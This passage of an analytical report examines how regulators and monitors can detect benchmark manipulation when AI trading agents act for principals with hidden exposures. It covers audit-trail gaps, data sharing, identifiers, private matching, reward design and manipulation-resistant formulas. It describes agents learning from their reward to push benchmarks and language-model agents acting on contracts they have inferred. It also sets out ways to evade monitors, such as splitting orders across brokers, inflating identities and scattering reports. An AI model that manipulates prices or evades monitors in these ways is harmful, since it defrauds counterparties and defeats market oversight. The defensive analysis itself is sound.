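FERC, which brought the electricity case against Barclays, once tried to collect some of this missing data routinely. In September 2015 it proposed that the operators of regional electricity markets supply an identifier for each trader, a list of its "connected entities", and a short description of each connection. In July it withdrew the proposal and issued a new one (FERC, 2016). According to Glick, the first version covered connections through ownership, employees, debt and contracts. The second left out debt and replaced employees with a narrower category of traders.

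The new version applied to electricity sellers and to firms that trade only financial products in these markets. Some of those firms trade virtual products, which are bids and offers for electricity that nobody will deliver. Others hold financial transmission rights, which pay according to the price difference between two places on the grid. A firm could trade one product at a loss to move a price and gain on the other. If it used two companies, a monitor would also need to know they were connected.

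In July 2019 FERC adopted other parts of the plan but dropped the connected-entity requirement, citing the difficulty and burden of reporting. Avangrid, an energy group, had said that compliance would require work by several departments in each of more than 50 companies. Dropping the requirement helped lower FERC's estimate of an average seller's first-year work from 40–100 hours to 35–78. It may have saved more time than this difference, because FERC also adjusted the estimate upward in response to complaints that it was too low.

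Glick dissented, arguing that FERC had not explained why the burden outweighed the benefit. He suggested that FERC could have phased in the requirement or left out contracts, which had drawn strong industry objections.

One of Glick's examples was Federico Corteggiano, a human trader. FERC had investigated Corteggiano's trading at Deutsche Bank, which settled in 2013 for a $1.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations. In July 2019, FERC's enforcement staff alleged that he took part in a similar scheme in California's electricity market while at another firm, Vitol. Glick compared FERC's position to a game of "whack-a-mole" and said it had no effective way to follow such a trader from one firm to the next.

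The law firm Troutman (2019) reported that FERC moved the record on connected entities to a separate docket for possible future consideration. FERC still did not require the data in February 2020, when it responded to requests to reconsider other parts of the rule. Glick (2020), in *Data Collection for Analytics and Surveillance and Market-Based Rate Purposes*, dissented again and wrote that many aspects of the proposal should have been a "no-brainer".

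The gap mainly affects routine screening. FERC's staff built their case against Vitol and Corteggiano without connected-entity reports, so an investigator who already has a suspect can still build a case. The reports would also have left out much of what the exposure test needs. A list showing that two companies share an owner doesn't show how much either gains when a price moves, or whether it gained from a rise or a fall on a particular day.

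Traders would also have to report truthfully. Glick noted that FERC's duty of candour, which forbids false or misleading statements to the regulator and to market operators, did not cover firms that trade only financial products. He cited a report alleging that one such firm, GreenHat Energy, had persuaded a grid operator to accept less collateral by pointing to contracts that did not provide the promised income. Glick took no position on whether the report was accurate, but if it was, the operator asked about a firm's position elsewhere and got a misleading answer.

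### What the US audit trail leaves out

The Consolidated Audit Trail is a much larger attempt to join records across markets. US exchanges and brokers report each order to it, along with every later change, transfer, cancellation and trade. The exchanges told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in July 2024 that the system was fully in place, and it took in 154 trillion events that year. It is the only source that gives US securities regulators order-level data across markets, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

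The US consolidated audit trail covers only listed shares, listed options, and shares that trade over the counter. In the CAT NMS Plan's *Expansion Report* (2017), the exchanges concluded that adding bonds and some sales of newly issued securities would be premature. The system also excludes futures. Roland (2019), in *Futures should be considered for inclusion in US consolidated audit trail database*, reported that Michael Simon, who chaired the system's operating committee, told a Senate committee that the industry would be fully occupied until the end of 2022 and that adding futures was something to address after that. The SEC's description of the system in April 2026 still did not include futures.

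What a regulator can find depends on where the agent's firm makes its gain. If an agent pushes up a share price to profit from listed options, the audit trail contains both sets of trades. A separate daily report lists each customer's large options positions, although the SEC says that these end-of-day summaries usually serve only as a starting point for an investigation. If the firm instead gains through futures or a private contract, the audit trail contains only the losing share trades.

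In the dispute over the VIX, the relevant records are split between two sets of data. The audit trail covers the options in the settlement auction but not the futures that pay out on the result. The US commodities regulator oversees futures and has its own data on them. To compare a bidder's positions in the options and the futures, a regulator would need both sets of records and a way to match the customers in them.

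Matching customers has become harder in one respect because, since January 2026, the audit trail no longer has to collect their names, addresses or other account details. It still gives each customer a code, so a regulator can follow one customer's trades through several brokers but has to ask the brokers separately for the name. The SEC acknowledges that a foreign customer may have several codes, which would hide the full extent of its trading.

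These omissions are deliberate, because a database of every investor's name and trades would be valuable to thieves and could intrude on the privacy of millions of innocent people. Cost is another constraint. The exchanges originally approved a budget of more than $248 million for 2025, compared with the SEC's 2016 estimate of about $56 million a year. They later cut that budget and approved about $156 million for 2026.

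One way to save money was to let the exchanges delete data after three years, or about 750 trading days. In the worked example, that much data is enough for a monitor that knows the direction of the firm's exposure, but one that doesn't would need 15 times as much.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed taking direct control of the audit trail from the exchanges and paying its own operating costs with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information as they do now, so the gap in futures and bonds would remain. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. *Letting the CAT in*, by the law firm Katten, explains that the current reporting rules remain in force in the meantime.

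### Bets on a thermometer

Prediction markets let people bet on almost any published number. The organisation that measures the number may have no part in the market and no record of who has bet on it. It may not have designed its measurements to withstand tampering, because nobody stood to gain much from changing them.

A weather sensor at Paris-Charles de Gaulle airport may be an example. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, the temperature it recorded rose sharply, then quickly fell back. A handful of new accounts on Polymarket, a prediction market, won large bets on the Paris temperature on those days, according to DL News. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that total betting each day was more than double the usual amount for Paris temperature contracts that month.

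Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and its sensor data. It then filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system, citing physical findings on one of its instruments. NPR (2026) reported that the spike stood out against another Paris sensor, and that a trader deleted their Polymarket account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. People online suggested that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. The police were still investigating in late April, and nothing in these accounts suggests that an AI agent was involved. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim for CNN, also describes the betting scam only as suspected.

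No single organisation had all the evidence. Météo-France could examine the sensor, while Polymarket had records of the bets. Even together, their records might not identify the culprit, because knowing which account won a bet doesn't establish who went near the thermometer.

The suspected tampering was unusually easy to notice because the temperature jumped and then fell within an evening, and a second sensor nearby allowed a comparison. A smaller change could be just as profitable. Suppose a contract pays if the day's high reaches 21 degrees, and the true high would be 20.8. Warming the sensor by 0.2 degrees would win the bet. The weather service would have little reason to question such a small difference unless it knew that a lot of money depended on the 21-degree mark.

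AI agents already trade on these markets. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded describes using Anthropic's Claude Code to build a system that trades on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. The article cites an estimate that AI agents operate more than 30 per cent of the wallets on Polymarket. The hydrologist's main worry is that many agents built on similar models will trade alike, not that they will tamper with the numbers they bet on.

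The article also notes that individuals who run such agents have no reporting duties, while regulators send their surveys of AI trading to banks and other regulated firms. It argues that only AI companies can see the scale of this trading, because the agents send requests to their models. This probably overstates what the companies can see, since an agent that runs an open model on its owner's computer sends them no requests. Even when a company has the requests, they may show that an agent bet on a temperature without showing whether anyone then warmed the sensor.

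### Records split among agents

The same problem can arise inside one organisation if several AI agents share a task. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) list 193 security threats to such systems and check how well 16 security frameworks cover them. Several of the threats concern people who have to approve or review what the agents do.

In one example, an agent's work triggers a second agent. The first agent's screen shows three tools and the second's shows four, but the full sequence uses eleven, and no screen shows them all. In another example, a person approves "Schedule follow-up emails" without seeing that this involves five tools, one of which queries a database of 50,000 customer records. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that an attacker could interfere with an agent's intermediate steps and leave its final answer looking harmless,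 so a monitor that checked only final answers would miss the interference.

These descriptions cover what could go wrong, not how often it does. The researchers used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidate threats, which a specialist then reviewed. Some of the gaps they describe are in what a screen displays, so an investigator can still reconstruct the sequence afterwards if the organisation keeps full logs for every agent.

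That becomes much harder when different organisations run the agents. Suppose the firm in the worked example uses a planning agent that knows about its contracts. The planning agent tells a broker's agent to buy 20 units and finish by the close. The broker's agent does so and keeps a complete, accurate log of the instruction, the orders and the prices, but the log contains no sign of the contracts.

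Testing the broker's agent would not help, because it has no side objective and would carry out the same instruction in the same way whether or not the firm held contracts. The contracts affected only the instruction, so a monitor would have to examine the planning agent or the firm that runs it. If the firm sent orders through several brokers, each would have a complete record of its own part but could not tell from it how much the firm was buying in total.

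## Ways to supply the missing data or do without it

In the worked example, the one fact the exchange lacks is the firm's exposure, which is on file at the venue where the firm holds its contracts. Some remedies are meant to combine the two sets of records. Others leave them separate and either remove the agent's reason to push the signal or make the signal harder to push.

### Agreements to share records

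Securities regulators already exchange records on request. Under a 2002 memorandum from IOSCO, their international association, a regulator can ask a counterpart abroad for trading records and the name of the person behind an account. More than 120 authorities have signed the memorandum. The records can show the size and direction of an exposure, but a regulator must already suspect someone before asking for them, so requests do little for routine screening.

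Regular data transfers are more useful because they let regulators check trades before anyone has complained. Since 2014, the US commodities regulator has sent FERC, the energy regulator, data on large traders' futures positions, so FERC's staff can compare a firm's gas or electricity trades with its futures positions. The data don't include positions too small to report or other kinds of stakes, such as shares in a gas producer.

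Comparable arrangements for AI agents are mostly proposals. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consider marketplaces where several organisations run agents under common rules. They suggest the rules should require each organisation to give the marketplace operator monitoring data on its agents, so that the operator can look for patterns across all of them. Sharing has to be compulsory because organisations usually benefit when their agents collude. Each organisation would also sign its logs cryptographically. A signature shows that the organisation committed to a record and that nobody has altered it since, but the record may have been false from the start.

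Any such agreement binds only those who join it. A marketplace can demand logs from its members, but a member can hold its contracts with an outsider. A manipulator who knows which venues share data will prefer a venue that doesn't share it.

Firms can also search their own records. LSEG (2026), the London Stock Exchange's parent company, announced a service that alerts clients to suspicious patterns in their own trades, using order data from over 40 UK and EU sources. This could help a firm that does not realise its agent is pushing a price. Davis (2026) reports in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that regulators are using AI to monitor exposures and communications. Better software can help regulators search the positions they have collected faster, but it cannot recover a contract that nobody reported.

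### Identifiers that lead back to a principal

Shared records help little if the same firm appears under a different name in each. Finance partly solves this with the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code held by more than two million organisations. The code links many of them to their parent companies. Since 2018, EU trade reports have also had to identify the person or algorithm responsible for each investment decision, so a European regulator can often tell which of a firm's algorithms made a trade.

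Outside regulated finance, identification of agents is patchy. Reid and colleagues describe Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. Nothing similar covers agents in general. Technical standards exist for credentials that would tie an agent to its principal, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Websites had the same problem until Let's Encrypt began issuing free security certificates automatically, and agents have no equivalent yet. Cancelling a credential is also difficult when no central body is in contact with everyone who might rely on it.

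Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could confirm only about 17,000 human principals. If there were no others, each had about 88 agents on average. A monitor that counted each agent as a separate person would badly overestimate how many people agreed with a rating.

The identifier has to follow the principal as well as the software. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that a developer whose "Model A" has been sanctioned could change 1 per cent of its parameters and release it as "Model A.1" with a clean record. They also suggest giving agents pseudonyms that change over time, so that the agents cannot form stable partnerships. A platform could combine these pseudonyms with a lasting identifier by showing agents only the pseudonyms and keeping the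 list that connects them private.

Even a perfect identifier for the broker's agent in the previous section would lead to the broker, not to the firm that had the motive and sent the instruction. Reid and colleagues describe taint tracing, which could help. It tags each instruction with its origin and keeps the tag through every later step, so the order to buy 20 units would still carry the tag of the firm's planning agent when it reached the exchange.

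Identity credentials don't always reveal who is in control. A manipulator can trade through a friend or an employee who has a genuine credential, and someone who runs an agent on a private computer may never apply for one. An identifier also doesn't show exposure, though it makes the other records easier to join if they exist.

### Declared exposures

A regulator can require principals to declare their stakes. As of 2026, regulators already require much of this for regulated derivatives. US brokers report large futures positions every day, and since 2014 EU law has required firms to report derivative contracts to central databases. An agent that votes on a leaderboard or bets on a temperature generally has no such duty.

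The exposure test needs only one figure for each settlement day, the principal's net exposure. To limit the paperwork, a regulator might ask only for exposures above 500,000 dollars a point, the level at which the push in the worked example breaks even. That threshold has to apply to the principal's total, because otherwise the firm could split its contracts among three companies with about 333,000 dollars a point each, and none would have to report. Calculating the total again requires reliable identifiers.

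Idowu and colleagues propose that platforms should also require documentation of an agent's objective function, the quantity it is built to maximise. If the documentation showed that a trading agent's score included firm-wide profit, a monitor would know to ask about the firm's contracts elsewhere.

The people with the most to hide have the most reason to make false declarations. Random audits, which Idowu and colleagues also recommend, partly address this problem. Suppose an auditor picks 1 per cent of trading days at random, obtains the firm's full accounts for those days and always recognises manipulation. The firm nets 200,000 dollars from each push, so the fine for a manipulated day would have to exceed 200,000 / 0.01 = 20 million dollars to make the push unprofitable on average. If the firm pushed on 100 days, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them was audited.

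Random selection also avoids the bias that SEBI introduced in the Jane Street case by choosing unusually profitable days. It still requires legal access to the accounts, and Idowu and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to arrange when different organisations control the agents.

### Matching two lists without showing them

Companies resist handing over their positions partly because a leak would let rivals trade against them. A cryptographic method called private set intersection lets two organisations find the names that appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. Suppose the exchange has a list of agents that bought suspiciously, and the contract venue has a list of accounts that gain when the benchmark rises. One version works like this:

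1. Both sides turn each principal's identifier into a number by the same public rule. Say that one firm's number is 4.
2. Each side picks a secret power. The exchange picks 3 and the venue picks 5. Both do their arithmetic modulo 23, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 23.
3. The exchange computes 4³ = 64, which leaves 18, and sends the 18. The venue raises it to its own power, and 18⁵ leaves 3.
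4. The venue does the same with its list. It computes 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12, and sends the 12. The exchange raises it to its power, and 12³ also leaves 3.

The results agree because the two powers can be applied in either order. A firm with the number 9 would end up with 6, so it would not match. Real systems use numbers so large that neither side can feasibly work out the other's secret, and each list stays disguised except where the two overlap.

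Google released software based on this idea in 2019 to let advertisers count how many people who saw an advertisement later bought the product. The software can also add up a value attached to the matching entries, such as the amount spent. A monitor could use this feature to learn the suspects' combined exposure without seeing individual contracts.

In a related approach that Reid and colleagues call selective disclosure, an agent proves a claim such as "sufficient funds" without revealing the account balance. A firm might similarly prove that its exposure was below $500,000 a point. Reid and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial in which 13 banks in the Swift payments network improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customers' data. The trial shows that some banks are willing to cooperate in this way, but it concerned payment fraud, and private matching to detect benchmark manipulation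 still appears to be only an idea.

Cryptography keeps the lists private but doesn't ensure that they are accurate. If the venue leaves out a favoured client, or the firm holds its contracts under another company's code, the calculation will run correctly and still report no match. A participant could also add a rival's name to its list to find out whether the rival has an exposure, so someone has to limit who can search and for what. A match would only be a reason to investigate, since an innocent hedger would also appear on both lists.

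### Keeping the exposure away from the agent

Barr and his co-authors, who described the gap in manipulation law, suggest keeping a firm's outside exposures out of its agent's reward and inputs. If the firm in the worked example scored its agent on trading costs alone, the contracts would give the agent no reason to move the benchmark.

Hiding the contracts from the agent's inputs is a much weaker safeguard if the reward still includes them. When the contracts always gain from a rise in the benchmark, an agent can learn from its reward alone to push the benchmark up, much as Shearer and Rauterberg's agents learned to manipulate theirs.

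Hidden inputs do help when the contracts gain from a rise on half of the days and from a fall on the other half. An agent that cannot tell which kind of day it is has an average exposure of zero and nothing to gain from pushing either way. But it might be able to guess, because its orders may include trades that hedge the contracts, settlement dates are public, and a language model with access to the firm's files could read about the contracts. If the agent guesses correctly on a share *q* of the days, its expected exposure is (2*q* − 1) million dollars a point.

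| Days guessed correctly | Most profitable push (points) | Average net gain per day ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 50,000 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 128,000 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 200,000 |

An agent whose reward excludes the contracts gains nothing from them, even if it guesses their terms perfectly. This is less certain for a language model that follows written instructions. If its operator tells it to serve the firm's interests, it may treat contracts it has inferred as part of its job, even though no numerical reward includes them.

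A firm can also put an exposure back into the reward by accident. Suppose the firm scores an agent on how far below the closing average it buys. The agent buys 15 units at 100, then pays 101 for the last five, which lifts the closing average from 100 to 100.4. It gains 15 × 0.4 = 6 on the early purchases and loses 5 × 0.6 = 3 on the late ones, for a net score of 3. If it had bought all 20 units at 100, it would have scored zero and saved its client 5. Comparing the agent's prices with the price just before its first order would remove this incentive.

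Hedging agents are a complication because they need to respond to the firm's exposures. The firm can tell such an agent how many units to buy without saying why, or it can use the reward described earlier, which calculates the contracts' payoff as if the agent's trades had not moved the benchmark.

All of this depends on the firm's cooperation. It protects a firm that does not want its agent to manipulate, which is worthwhile because agents can easily learn to do so. A firm that wants manipulation can train the agent on trading costs to satisfy inspectors and still send it instructions designed to help the contracts.

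### Weighting trades by size

A benchmark's administrator can make manipulation more expensive whatever the firm intends. Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, study an administrator who sees the price and size of each trade but not the traders' exposures. The benchmark is a weighted sum of the prices:

benchmark = *f*(*s*₁) × *X*₁ + *f*(*s*₂) × *X*₂ + …

Here *X* is the price of a trade, *s* is its size, and *f* is the weight the administrator gives to trades of that size. Each trader knows its own exposure and decides whether to trade at a distorted price. The administrator chooses *f* to minimize the expected squared error while keeping the benchmark right on average when nobody manipulates.

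Their first practical conclusion is that very small trades should have almost no weight in a benchmark. Suppose a benchmark is made up of 20 trades totaling 2,000 units, and each trade has a weight of 0.05. A trader whose contracts gain 1,000 dollars for each point the benchmark rises buys a single unit for one dollar more than it is worth. This costs one dollar, raises the benchmark by 0.05 points and earns 50 dollars on the contracts. If the weights were proportional to size, the same trade would raise the benchmark by 1/2,000 of a point and earn only 50 cents.

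Proportional weights do not solve the problem for large exposures. Overpaying by *z* dollars a unit for *s* units costs *s* × *z* dollars and moves the benchmark by *s* × *z* / 2,000. The attack is therefore profitable whenever the contracts gain more than 2,000 dollars a point. In general, this simple attack is profitable once the contracts cover more units than the trades behind the benchmark, and in several commodity markets they cover many times more.

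Duffie and Dworczak therefore find that the weight given to a trade should rise with its size and then level off. In their examples, a weight that rises in a straight line up to a threshold and stays constant above it comes close to the best formula. This cap limits the influence of the largest trades, which the traders with the strongest incentives to manipulate are likely to make. With a threshold of 200 units, a trade of 1,000 units would count no more than one of 200.

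The obvious response is for a trader to divide the 1,000 units into five trades of 200. Duffie and Dworczak's basic model rules this out by merging all of a trader's trades into one, but an administrator can do that only if it knows which accounts belong to the same trader. Duffie and Dworczak show that if the administrator cannot detect splitting, the best formula of this type is the volume-weighted average price, because it gives five trades of 200 the same total weight as one trade of 1,000. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange uses such averages to settle some futures. The journal version, *Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021), also identifies the only formula of this type that withstands a certain form of collusion among traders.

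The most accurate benchmark usually allows some manipulation, because a formula that removes every incentive to manipulate makes inefficient use of honest data (World Economic Forum, *How to make financial benchmarks more robust*, 2014). Suppose one formula has a noise variance of 1 and lets a manipulator shift the benchmark by 0.4 points, while another prevents manipulation but has a variance of 1.3. The expected squared errors are 1 + 0.4² = 1.16 and 1.3, so the first is more accurate.

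Accuracy may be the wrong goal, though. For someone with contracts tied to the benchmark, the gains and losses from noise will largely cancel out over a year, while the manipulator's push takes money from the same side every day. A regulator who cares about that transfer could reasonably prefer the noisier formula.

### Mean, median or trimmed mean

Duffie and Dworczak's weights depend only on a trade's size, so their model excludes formulas that ignore unusual prices. The best-known of these is the median, or middle value. Another is the trimmed mean, which drops some of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. The table compares the formulas on five reports, with the trimmed mean dropping the highest and lowest.

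| Reports | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 98, 99, 100, 101, **112** | 102 | 100 | 100 |
| **112**, 99, 100, 101, 102 | 102.8 | 101 | 101 |
| **112**, **112**, **112**, 101, 102 | 107.8 | 108.7 | 112 |

Raising the top report to 112 doesn't change the median, because that report was already above the middle. Raising the bottom report moves it across the middle, and the median rises to the next value, 101. The median is the worst of the three once the manipulator controls a majority of the reports, although it looks the safest in both of these cases.

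Hernando-Veciana (2026), in *From Means to Medians*, asks which formula costs the most to move by a given amount. Changing a price has a fixed cost and a variable cost that grows with the size of the change. The mean is best if fixed costs are negligible and each further point costs more than the last, while the median is best if variable costs are negligible.

To see why, suppose all five reports are 100 and a manipulator wants to raise the benchmark to 101. Changing a report by *q* points has a variable cost of *q*² dollars, and any fixed cost is 10 dollars per report. The table shows the cheapest way to do this under each formula.

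| Formula | Variable cost only | Fixed cost only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $5 | $10 | $32.50 |
| Trimmed mean | $4 | $20 | $36.75 |
| Median | $3 | $30 | $33 |

With only the variable cost, the manipulator spreads the change across reports, raising all five by one point to move the mean but only three to move the median. With only the fixed cost, it changes as few reports as possible. Raising one report by five points is enough to move the mean, but moving the median still requires changing three. When both costs apply, the trimmed mean costs the most to move.

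Hernando-Veciana gives a formula for how much to trim. Let *c*(*q*) be the variable cost, *k* the fixed cost and Δ the push that the designer wants to prevent. The best share to discard at each end is

½ × (1 − *c*′(2Δ) / average cost)

where *c*′(2Δ) is the cost of the last bit of a change of 2Δ, and the average cost is (*k* + *c*(2Δ)) / 2Δ. In the example, *c*′(2) is 4 and the average cost is (10 + 4) / 2 = 7, so the best share is ½ × (1 − 4/7), or about 21 per cent. Dropping one report in five at each end is very close to that.

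The formula assumes that all the honest prices are the same, and it applies only when the fixed cost is large enough relative to the push. Its result also depends on the size of the push, so a designer who doesn't know how large a push manipulators will attempt has no single best choice. To prevent a push of half a point in this example, the designer should discard about 41 per cent of the prices at each end, which is nearly the same as taking the median. Against a push of two points, an ordinary mean does better than any trimmed mean.

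The theory could explain why traditional benchmarks, such as the 4pm exchange rates set in London, are usually means, while medians are common in decentralised finance, where automated contracts on blockchains do the lending and trading. A manipulator there can borrow large sums for an instant at little cost, but may have to pay heavily each time to get a trade into the right place in the order of transactions. In one attack on the trading platform Mango Markets, a trader spent 10 million dollars inflating the price of a token, used the token as collateral to borrow more than 116 million, and defaulted.

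Hernando-Veciana finds that a benchmark should give less weight to prices that are easier to move. When there are only variable costs, a price that costs twice as much to move at the margin should get twice the weight. A benchmark based on trades from the whole day could therefore give less weight to the quiet hours.

These results show which formula is hardest to manipulate, but they don't account for how precisely it measures an honest market. If honest reports follow a bell curve, the median of a large sample has about 57 per cent more variance than the mean. Duffie and Dworczak note that nobody had worked out whether the median's resistance to manipulation outweighs this loss of precision in a setting like theirs.

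A median is also unreliable if one agent can inflate the number of reports. If an agent adds six reports of 112 under invented names to the five honest ones, the median of the eleven is 112. Moving a median normally takes a fixed amount of effort because each separate report is hard to change, but an agent that can easily create identities avoids that effort.

### Whether a resistant signal hides the attempt

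If an agent raises the top report from 102 to 112, the median stays at 100, so a monitor that tracks only the median will miss the attempt. The mean would have risen by two points. In either case, the report of 112 stands out among the individual reports, so the monitor needs to keep them after calculating the benchmark.

A more careful agent could avoid such an outlier by raising the bottom report from 98 to 101, which moves the median to 101 and leaves every report between 99 and 102. Hernando-Veciana shows that when larger changes are even slightly harder to make, the easiest attack on a median moves reports exactly to the target. In a large sample, this leaves a lopsided cluster at the target. Suppose 1,000 honest reports follow a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 1, and a manipulator wants a median of 100.1. About 40 reports have to move from below 100.1 to exactly 100.1.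 A monitor would normally expect only about four reports within a hundredth of a point around that value.

The manipulator could hide the cluster by scattering those 40 reports above 100.1, at some extra cost. If the signal is a mean, and each further point a report is moved costs more than the last, the cheapest attack raises every report by the same amount. That leaves even less evidence of this kind, because the pattern of reports keeps its shape and looks as it would after ordinary good news.

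Making a signal harder to move can also make any remaining distortion harder to detect. Suppose a new formula doubles the trading cost of moving the benchmark in the worked example. The agent's most profitable push falls from 0.4 points to 0.2, and the firm's net gain falls from 200,000 dollars a day to 100,000. But a monitor that averages the benchmark without a reference needs 900 days instead of 225 to detect the smaller push. The firm would net 90 million dollars before detection, compared with 45 million under the old formula.

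That comparison assumes the firm keeps going because every small push is profitable. If each push also carried a fixed cost of 150,000 dollars, from fees or the expected penalty from random audits, the firm would still make 50,000 dollars a day under the old formula but would lose 50,000 under the new one, so it would no longer have a reason to manipulate the benchmark.
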